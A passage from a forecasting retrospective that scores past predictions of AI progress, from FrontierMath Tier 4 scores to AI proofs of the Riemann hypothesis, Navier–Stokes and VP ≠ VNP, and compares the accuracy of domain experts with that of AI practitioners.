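The arrival of reasoning training was the best available signal, though nobody yet knew how much it would add. In interviews that Epoch AI published around that time, Tao said AI models were bad at learning from a failed approach, partly because mathematicians publish only their successes. Epoch suggested reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning as one possible remedy. None of the four mathematicians interviewed had mentioned it, and Epoch left open whether it would be enough. A forecaster who knew about o1 had good reason to widen the range of possible scores for 2025, but not to predict a particular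 score.

Forecasting became easier once o3's score was public. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecast as 40 per cent and the actual best score as 40.7. The same people were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, so their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. But they were forecasting one year ahead, in the middle of the scale, where a percentage is most informative.

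The scores also depended on how the tester ran the model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32 per cent in one setup and 11 per cent in another. That 21-point gap is larger than the gain from o3's 24 per cent to the best score at the end of 2025.

### Scores near 100

Errors in the benchmark start to matter when scores are high. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues checked a sample and estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. By June 2026 the figure was 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 31 unchanged. A model that solved every error-free problem might therefore have scored little more than 60 per cent on the old version.

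This makes the record scores hard to read as one series. The log-odds below use the launch score of three problems out of 48.

| Model | Tier 4 version | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | 6% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83% | 1.6 |
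| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The rise from 38 to 83 per cent reflects both better models and a better answer key. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent by solving 18 problems. If all 18 were among the roughly 30 sound problems in the private set, it solved about 60 per cent of the sound problems.

A back-test from March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro set its record, shows how much this matters. Each projection in the table extends the rate of improvement between the launch score and that record.

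| Method | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Reaches 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | 77% | April 2027 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 90% | End of 2026 |
| Log-odds, counting sound problems only | 97% | August 2026 |

The last row comes closest to what happened, but nobody could have calculated it in March, because Epoch had not yet published the errors. The middle row could have been calculated then and was only a few months late. A forecaster who ignored Tier 4's scores and assumed it would follow the same path as MATH, which took 3.4 years to go from 7 to 95 per cent, would have expected saturation in late 2028, more than two years too late.

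Traders expected an even lower score than the straight-line projection in percentage points. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had a median forecast of about 68 per cent for the end of the year and put the chance of a score of 90 or more at 4 per cent. The best score reached that range only four months later, giving the 4 per cent forecast a Brier score of 0.92 and a logarithmic score of 3.2, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' on the olympiad. The market's rules allowed for a corrected version of the benchmark, so traders could have assigned a higher probability to a large increase.

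The number of problems that at least one model had solved was another useful signal of future scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the best single score before GPT-5.2 Pro as 19 per cent, but different models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31 per cent, which raised the combined total to 17 problems, or 35 per cent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the next record as 38 per cent. It makes sense that one model would soon solve reliably what several had solved occasionally. On FrontierMath as a whole, the best single score lagged behind the combined total for longer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 finding that models had solved 57 per cent of the problems at least once, but the best single score at the end of that year was still 40.7 per cent.

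OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the original private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so forecasters also had to consider whether its models' scores were genuine. The models did better on the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen, which is evidence against cheating. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50 per cent of those problems and 18 per cent of the others, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 and 25 per cent respectively.

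Astra's 97.6 per cent is 40 problems out of 41, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 87 to 99.9 per cent. For Claude Fable 5, OpenAI reports 87.8 per cent and QbitAI 90.2, a difference of one problem. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which scores can keep rising after models approach the maximum score on any one test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record score of 170 for Astra on the mathematics version of the index.

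Scores on the next benchmark are close to zero again. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3 per cent, and the four other models solved none. A model with a true success rate of 3 per cent would still have about a one in eight chance of solving none of the 68, so these scores are weak evidence that Astra is better than the others, and almost no evidence of when a model will solve half.

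## Mathematics: predictions about theorems and open problems

Unlike olympiad and benchmark problems, research problems have no known answers, and mathematicians have no ratings. The only way to check a forecast about research is therefore to look at what machines have proved and how much help people gave them. The oldest such forecast is from the 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell also predicted a computer chess champion. They said that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

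### The theorem due by 1967

Simon and Newell had some reason for optimism. In 1956 they and Cliff Shaw had built the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. But people had proved those theorems decades earlier, and no computer had proved an important new one by 1967.

When the prediction came true depends on how much of the work the machine has to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to a long list of cases, which a computer checked. In 1989 another team used a computer to rule out a kind of finite geometry called a projective plane of order 10. Sullivan noted that both proofs required human thought as well as computers.

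Sullivan's preferred candidate was the Robbins problem. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a short set of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Some of the century's best mathematicians failed to solve it before a program at Argonne National Laboratory found the proof in 1996. This time the machine did the proving, but it did not discover the theorem, because Robbins had already asked the question. The answer also mattered little outside logic.

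A result from November 2026 fits the whole prediction much better. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) by the method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a faster method, and mathematicians have since tried to find the smallest possible exponent, known as ω. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many colleagues were extremely confident it was 2. OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4. Because the experts expected a different number, the AI discovered the theorem as well as proving it.

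| Candidate | Year | What the machine did | Error (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Checked cases for a human argument | −9 | 0.53 |
| Projective plane of order 10 | 1989 | Searched cases for a human argument | −22 | 0.31 |
| Robbins problem | 1996 | Found the proof | −29 | 0.26 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2026 | Found the statement and the proof | −59 | 0.14 |

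If a computer only had to find a proof, the time Simon and Newell predicted was too short by a factor of about four, the same as for chess. It was too short by a factor of seven if the computer also had to discover the theorem itself and the theorem had to be important.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who also wrote about intelligent machines, made a bolder forecast in 1962. He expected people to build a machine that could design better machines, after which they could let machines tackle "all the most difficult problems of science". He guessed that this first machine would be built in 1978 and cost about $500 million (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016). By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years, which was still far too early.

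### Assistant, co-author or superior

Later forecasts are easy to confuse because they describe different roles for the machine: an assistant that calculates and checks, a co-author that contributes ideas, or a mathematician that finds proofs the best humans can't.

In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, the summary of a July 2017 talk, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2017) wrote that computers would probably surpass humans at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". If that means at least two decades, he expected this to happen in 2037 or later. The forecast came true early if it is read as a deadline. It is easier to judge than most forecasts because Gowers limited it to finding proofs.

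In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers contrasted programs that imitate how people find proofs with programs that rely on speed and memory. He argued that researchers would have to return to the first approach to make progress. The systems of 2026 don't show whether he was right, because they learned from human mathematics but also ran in enormous numbers.

In *Will Computers Outsmart Mathematicians?* (2021), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told a public audience to think of a computer as an "unimaginative but efficient" assistant. He also reminded them that programs had been poor at chess until IBM got involved and poor at Go until DeepMind did. This comparison with chess and Go predicted the next five years better than his description of what computers could do at the time.

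In 2022, Lance Fortnow, an American complexity theorist who studies how much computation problems require, wrote that he hoped an AI would one day take one of his papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them, but he thought this was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch, he admits that he had not imagined AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

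In *Embracing Change and Resetting Expectations* (2023), an essay for Microsoft, Terence Tao expected the AI of 2026, when used properly, to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. In November 2026, a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention. The three researchers checked the argument and simplified it. Tao's forecast was close, since the AI contributed more ideas than most co-authors do, though people still had to verify them.

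The earliest accurate prediction of when machines would surpass mathematicians came from Christian Szegedy, an AI practitioner and computer scientist formerly at Google. According to the New York Times article *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (2023), he predicted in 2019 that a computer would match or exceed the problem-solving ability of the best mathematicians within a decade. In 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026.

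That article annoyed some mathematicians. An essay in Boston Review cites its title as an example of the media repeating the AI industry's claims, and describes an argument that had been circulating among mathematicians: people said AI could never solve Go, AI solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, and therefore AI will "solve" mathematics. The essay is right that this is a bad argument. Go has fixed rules and a winner, and AlphaGo did not show that the same methods would work where the moves and the goal are less clear. The results themselves, which were improving quickly by then, gave forecasters better evidence.

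### From small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis

The first contributions to research were modest. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. But nobody specializes in all 67 problems, so the system already had an advantage in breadth.

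In 2026 AI began to surprise specialists with its ideas. Nature describes an AI solution to problem 1196 on the list of questions left by Paul Erdős that used a strategy experts had not expected. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (June 2026) reports that AI tools still performed unevenly when mathematicians used them and that checking their work took real effort. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said everybody was impressed, but that AI didn't always get things right.

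On 10 August Anthropic announced that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it improved a longstanding related result, raising the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

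Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that week that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter much more enthusiastic about AI, wrote the same month of a future OpenAI model solving it "next year". Both underestimated how soon a proof would come. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced one on 20 November, 102 days after the company had reported Claude's failure. Scientific American was right that a better bound on the zeros is not a step towards proving the whole hypothesis. But the August result was strong evidence about timing, because it showed that a company was working on the problem with a model able to produce new mathematics in the same area.

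By then OpenAI had already solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In September OpenAI announced a proof that they can. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the proof took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents. Navier–Stokes was the second Millennium problem to be solved, and the first solved by AI. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* adds that mathematicians had been exchanging rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

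People had already done much of the preparatory work for that proof. According to Quanta Magazine, in 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations of fluid in a cylinder to look for a breakdown of the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes. Later researchers could concentrate on promising situations like this one.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent. That rate would be low for a benchmark, but it is very high for research, where mathematicians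 can spend years on a single problem.

Alpöge collaborated with Claude on his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, without an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day and confirmed it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day as the Riemann proof.

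According to a Yam News report on all seven Millennium problems, several were still open in late November, including P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem.

The next table scores the dated forecasts. There is no agreed event that marks when machines surpass humans at finding proofs, so the table uses the autumn of 2026, when AI solved one Millennium problem and did much of the work on another. If the standard were instead that a machine can solve most of the problems mathematicians give it, those forecasts would remain open.

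| Made | Forecaster | Group | Forecast | Error (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Good | Both | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science, 1978 | −48 or worse | 0.25 or less |
| 2017 | Gowers | Mathematician | Surpass humans at finding proofs, 2037 or later | At least +11 | At least 2.2 |
| 2019 | Szegedy | AI practitioner | Match or exceed the best problem-solvers by 2029 | +3 | 1.43 |
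| 2022 | Szegedy | AI practitioner | The same, by 2026 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2023 | Tao | Mathematician | Trustworthy co-author, 2026 | 0 | 1.00 |

Szegedy's revised date and Tao's are equally accurate, although Szegedy expected much more to happen by 2026. Tao's forecast came true, but someone who relied on it would have been unprepared for AI that could solve a Millennium problem.

### What forecasters expected for the Millennium problems

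Forecasters on Metaculus did well over a short period. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave it a 1 per cent chance, and no solution came until OpenAI's proof, fourteen months after the deadline.

The largest set of probabilities comes from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between August and September 2025 it asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, so again most were not mathematicians. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The superforecasters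 and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely with one another. For 2030, a quarter of them put the chance at 50 per cent or higher and another quarter put it at 10 per cent or lower.

The sceptics pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They said the rest would need deep conceptual breakthroughs, which the current kind of AI could not produce. One mathematician objected that olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve. Some cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, that AI was "very far away" from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

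The optimists relied on a January 2025 remark by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Counting to the end of the eighteen months, his forecast was about two months early, though a different company reached a solution first.

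Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave the most weight to Hassabis's remark. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that he put the chance at 40 per cent by 2030, about twice the median for both the experts and the other superforecasters. He reasoned that because he could not judge the mathematics, he had to judge whether Hassabis was a serious person. Company insiders have also been badly wrong, as the Deep Thought team was about its own schedule, but they know which problems their company is working on, while a forecaster who ignores them has to guess.

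For 2027 Mayland gave only 2 per cent, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It took seven years to recognise Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved. A solution announced in September 2026 cannot meet the conditions before late 2028, so the official answer for 2027 will be no, which gives Mayland a Brier score of 0.0004 and the experts 0.01.

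These scores reflect how carefully forecasters read the rules rather than how well they foresaw progress in AI. If the question had been whether a correct proof would exist by the end of 2027, the experts' 10 per cent would have scored 0.81. Mayland would presumably have given that question a higher probability. The experts' 20 per cent for 2030 was effectively a forecast for about three years ahead, because the two-year wait meant that someone had to publish a solution by the end of 2028. A valid proof arrived after one year.

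A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), was even further off. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, its 17 forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in December 2035 and gave only a 26.5 per cent chance that it would happen before 2030. A solution counts only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published the proof. Journals can be slow, but hardly slow enough to explain nine years, so most of that delay must have come from doubts about AI.

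### P versus NP

P versus NP is one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every possible group. Thousands of other problems are equivalent to finding such a group, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Most experts believe no such method exists, or P ≠ NP.

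Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, two leading complexity theorists, both think P ≠ NP is true but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. Aaronson wrote on 25 November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Eight days later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow repeated a belief he has held for years: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

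Aaronson was reacting to a week of results, the most relevant of which was a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant proposed this algebraic version of P ≠ NP in the 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, too, the permanent is the determinant with its minus signs changed to plus signs. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly, but nobody has found a fast way to calculate the permanent. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November that no fast way exists using only addition and multiplication.

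Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations for a table with *n* rows as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). If the constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, this equals *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3). That power is 2 for 256 rows and 3 for 134 million. It grows very slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed number, whereas a method counts as fast only if a fixed power of *n* is enough. The bound may be far below the number of operations actually needed. The best known method takes about 2*ⁿ*, a 78-digit number for 256 rows.

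Proofs like this establish lower bounds, meaning that every possible method needs at least a certain amount of work. P ≠ NP is also a lower-bound statement. Aaronson was even more surprised by the proof that matrix multiplication needs an exponent above 2, because he had never expected that to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. On the same evening, OpenAI settled how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, when only simple linear operations are allowed. That question had been open since the 1960s.

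The method also encouraged Aaronson. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. He thinks this should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier, a result showing that a large class of arguments cannot prove P ≠ NP if modern cryptography is secure.

Fortnow considers VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, but doesn't think it provides a method for P versus NP. Programs that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones. For instance, trying random numbers is enough to test whether an algebraic formula always gives zero, but there is no known fast way to test whether any input makes a logical formula true, which is as hard as the Facebook problem. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every efficient program, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow says nobody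 has a good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people could not solve the problem in hundreds of years. Patrick's example was the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Someone a few centuries ago might have thought it unprovable because it requires ruling out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed it.

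Patrick's objection is strong. Fortnow gives good reasons to think that P versus NP is harder than VP versus VNP, but much could change in a lifetime at the pace of 2026. The lack of a promising approach was also a reason to doubt that anyone would soon prove a lower bound for matrix multiplication. Fortnow wrote in November that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, except on P versus NP, which he believes needs techniques that AI won't find on its own.

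Aaronson's reasoning also has a gap. He had ranked two problems as about equally hard, and AI solved one of them, but that could mean either that the other is now within reach or that he was wrong to rank them together. He also gives no date. The day before he called a proof "not far", he asked whether it would come the next day, the next month or in a year, and answered that nobody knew.

His probabilities are for whether P ≠ NP is true. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow any method for such problems must be, and he lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 per cent. After the VP ≠ VNP result he raised it to 96. Someone could be certain that P ≠ NP and still expect the proof to take a century, so these figures cannot settle his disagreement with Fortnow.

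### Do machines now surpass mathematicians?

Machines already surpass human experts in important respects at proving statements that people have written down. No mathematician has ever made progress on 372 open problems at once. Gómez-Serrano told Physics World that AI was producing results in a day or two that would have taken a person months. AI still fails on most of the open problems people give it, and mathematicians remain useful partners, as Alpöge was for Claude. This resembles chess just after 1997, when people could still compete with machines in some matches.

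However, Robbins, Riemann, Valiant and Erdős posed most of the problems described above, and people decided which ones to give to the models. OpenAI's Noam Brown said after the company's August 2026 announcement that its model Astra was not "posing interesting new conjectures" or building new branches of mathematics. His admission is credible because he had a commercial reason to claim more, though he was describing one model three months before the Riemann proof. The exponent of 9/4 is a partial exception, because AI found an answer that few experts had considered, although experts had been asking the question since the 1960s.

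Mathematicians also build theories, which supply concepts that later make many problems easier. None of the 2026 results clearly produced such a theory. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP did not use geometric complexity theory, a programme that specialists had developed partly to separate the permanent from the determinant, and Fortnow could not say what that meant for the programme's future. Proving the result without the theory is impressive, but it does not give people the understanding they had hoped to gain from the theory. Some mathematicians who spoke to Live Science in 2026 speculated that AI might soon invent new fields. One also expected it to work through the existing literature within "the next few years".

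Machines have done worst at explaining. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and got more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why. Aaronson expects it could take people years to understand the new solutions. Khanna and his colleagues worked to understand the solution to their network problem themselves, which made their paper more useful to other researchers.

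How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. The mathematician David Bessis distinguishes official mathematics from a "secret" kind. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he says he always knew that the public misunderstood mathematics, but never expected this to threaten its existence. If universities and funders pay mathematicians mainly for theorems, machines can replace much of that work, but if they pay for understanding, someone still has to make sense of a proof that nobody can read.

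Gowers has proposed a test for AI that falls between proving theorems and building theories. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he will accept that AI has passed when it produces a proof as surprising as the 2016 result on the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from a grid, with three positions in each direction, without any three lying in a line. The 2016 proof gave a far better limit by a method he had never considered trying. He expects AI to pass the test. He also argued that a system fast enough to try everything has little reason to learn which ideas to ignore, and suggested rewarding models for exploring fewer dead ends. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are plausible candidates because they took a route that specialists had not, although both end with diagonalisation, one of the oldest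 techniques in the field.

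## Weighing domain experts against AI practitioners

Thirty dated forecasts from the four fields have an error that can be measured in years. The table below sorts them by whether the forecaster was a domain expert, an AI practitioner, both or neither. Simon and Newell's forecast about a theorem is measured against the Robbins proof of 1996.

| Group | Forecaster | Field | Made | Forecast | Error (years) | Ratio |
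|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Averbakh | Chess | 1963 | Competes with grandmasters, about 1998 | +10 | 1.40 |
| Domain expert | Valvo | Chess | 1981 | World champion, 1991 | −6 | 0.63 |
| Domain expert | Kasparov | Chess | 1988 | No win over a grandmaster before 2000 | At least +12 | Over 14 |
| Domain expert | Forum member | Go | 2012 | Professional loses an even game, 2022 | +7 | 3.33 |
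| Domain expert | Gowers | Mathematics | 2017 | Surpasses people at proofs, 2037 or later | At least +11 | At least 2.2 |
| Domain expert | Tao | Mathematics | 2023 | Trustworthy co-author, 2026 | 0 | 1.00 |
| AI practitioner | Simon and Newell | Chess | 1957 | World champion by 1967 | −30 | 0.25 |
| AI practitioner | Simon and Newell | Mathematics | 1957 | Important new theorem by 1967 | −29 | 0.26 |
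| AI practitioner | McCarthy and Michie | Chess | 1968 | Beats Levy by 1978 | −11 | 0.48 |
| AI practitioner | Newborn | Chess | 1981 | World champion by 1986 | −11 | 0.31 |
| AI practitioner | Dan and Kathe Spracklen | Chess | 1981 | World champion, 1996 | −1 | 0.94 |
| AI practitioner | Thompson | Chess | 1981 | World champion after 2001 | At least +4 | Over 1.25 |
| AI practitioner | Hsu | Chess | 1989 | Beats champion, 1994 | −3 | 0.63 |
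| AI practitioner | Hyatt | Chess | 1989 | Beats champion, 2000 | +3 | 1.38 |
| AI practitioner | Deep Thought team | Chess | 1990 | Beats champion, perhaps 1992 | −5 | 0.29 |
| AI practitioner | Hyatt | Chess | 1993 | Beats champion, 2010–2020 | +18 | 5.50 |
| AI practitioner | Levy | Go | From about 1994 | Champion level, about 2035 | +19 | About 1.9 |
| AI practitioner | Yamashita | Go | 2011 | Surpasses people, 2015 | −1 | 0.80 |
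| AI practitioner | Coulom | Go | 2014 | Wins without handicap, about 2024 | +8 | 5.00 |
| AI practitioner | Szegedy | Mathematics | 2019 | Matches best problem-solvers by 2029 | +3 | 1.43 |
| AI practitioner | Szegedy | Mathematics | 2022 | The same, by 2026 | 0 | 1.00 |
| AI practitioner | Hassabis | Mathematics | 2025 | Millennium problem by mid-2026 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both | Good | Mathematics | 1962 | Hardest problems of science, 1978 | −48 or worse | 0.25 or less |
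| Both | Levy's trend line | Chess | 1986 | Beats champion, 1994 | −3 | 0.73 |
| Both | Berliner | Chess | 1989 | Stronger than Kasparov by 1992 | −5 | 0.38 |
| Both | Kaufman | Chess | 1989 | Beats champion, 1995 | −2 | 0.75 |
| Both | Levy | Chess | 1989 | Beats champion, 2014 | +17 | 3.13 |
| Both | AlQuraishi, published | Proteins | 2018 | Score of about 85 in 2022 | +2 | 2.00 |
| Both | AlQuraishi, recalled | Proteins | 2018 | Scores above 90, about 2028 | +8 | 5.00 |
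| Neither | Hut | Go | 1997 | About 2097 | +81 | 5.26 |

AI practitioners in chess are the only group with enough forecasts in one field for a meaningful median. They made nine, while no other group made more than four in any field. Their median error is −3 years and their median ratio is 0.63, so the typical forecast predicted that machines would take about two-thirds as long as they did.

Across all fields, the sixteen forecasts by practitioners have a median error close to zero and a median ratio of 0.92. The six by domain experts have a median error of +8.5 years and a median ratio of at least 1.8. The seven by people who were both have medians of −2 years and 0.75, but Levy and AlQuraishi made four of them.

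The practitioners' median looks good because their early and late errors cancel out, but half of their forecasts were wrong by five years or more. Four of the five domain experts who were wrong were late, but this could easily be chance, since five coin tosses give at least four heads about 19 per cent of the time.

The selection of forecasts affects the results for both groups. The table omits domain experts who refused to give a date. Counting Smyslov's "never" of 1963 and Kasparov's of 1989 as very late dates would raise the domain experts' median error above +10 years. For practitioners, the table includes deadlines that machines missed but omits those they met, which makes the group look more overoptimistic than it was. Adding Tony Marsland's 1991 deadline of 2016 as a point forecast moves the chess median from −3 to −2.

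The forecasters also rarely answered the same question at the same time. They did at the 1981 chess championship, where the chess player Valvo's error of −6 years fell within the programmers' range of −11 to more than +4, but one player is too few to represent a group.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask and use the same wording for everyone. The largest survey series covers only AI practitioners, with no matching sample of Go players or mathematicians.

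Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The replies came in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all the questions and received 738 responses from about 4,271 authors, a response rate of 17 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) widened the survey to six conferences and journals in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

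Each survey asked when certain tasks would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could manage them within a year if it chose to. Three of the tasks concern Go or mathematics:

- Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million against itself.
- Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.
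- Routinely and autonomously prove theorems that top journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems.

The 2023 survey added a fourth, which was to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium problem, without further human input.

| Survey | Go with human-like training | Putnam | Publishable theorems | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, median answer | 2024–2025 | 2051 | 2066 | – |
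| 2022, median answer | 2032 | 2027 | 2037 | – |
| 2016, pooled estimate | 2034 | 2050 | 2060 | – |
| 2023, pooled estimate | By 2033 | By 2033 | 2045 | 2050 |

The median answers come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The pooled estimates average the probability curves of all respondents, including those who got a differently worded question, so they are not comparable with the medians. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 waves directly, they found almost no change in the theorem date, so its apparent slip from 2037 to 2045 was not real. The Go date moved about one and a half years earlier and the Putnam date about three, both within the range of chance.

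The forecasts changed most between 2016 and 2022, when the Putnam date moved 24 years earlier and the theorem date 29 years earlier. Google published Minerva in the middle of the 2022 survey, although nobody has shown that it changed the answers. The 2016 medians were also not very reliable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 follow-up survey, gives the spread of 18 answers from 2016 about the Putnam. The dates for a 50% chance ranged from 5 to 1,000 years away, with the middle half between about 11 and 65.

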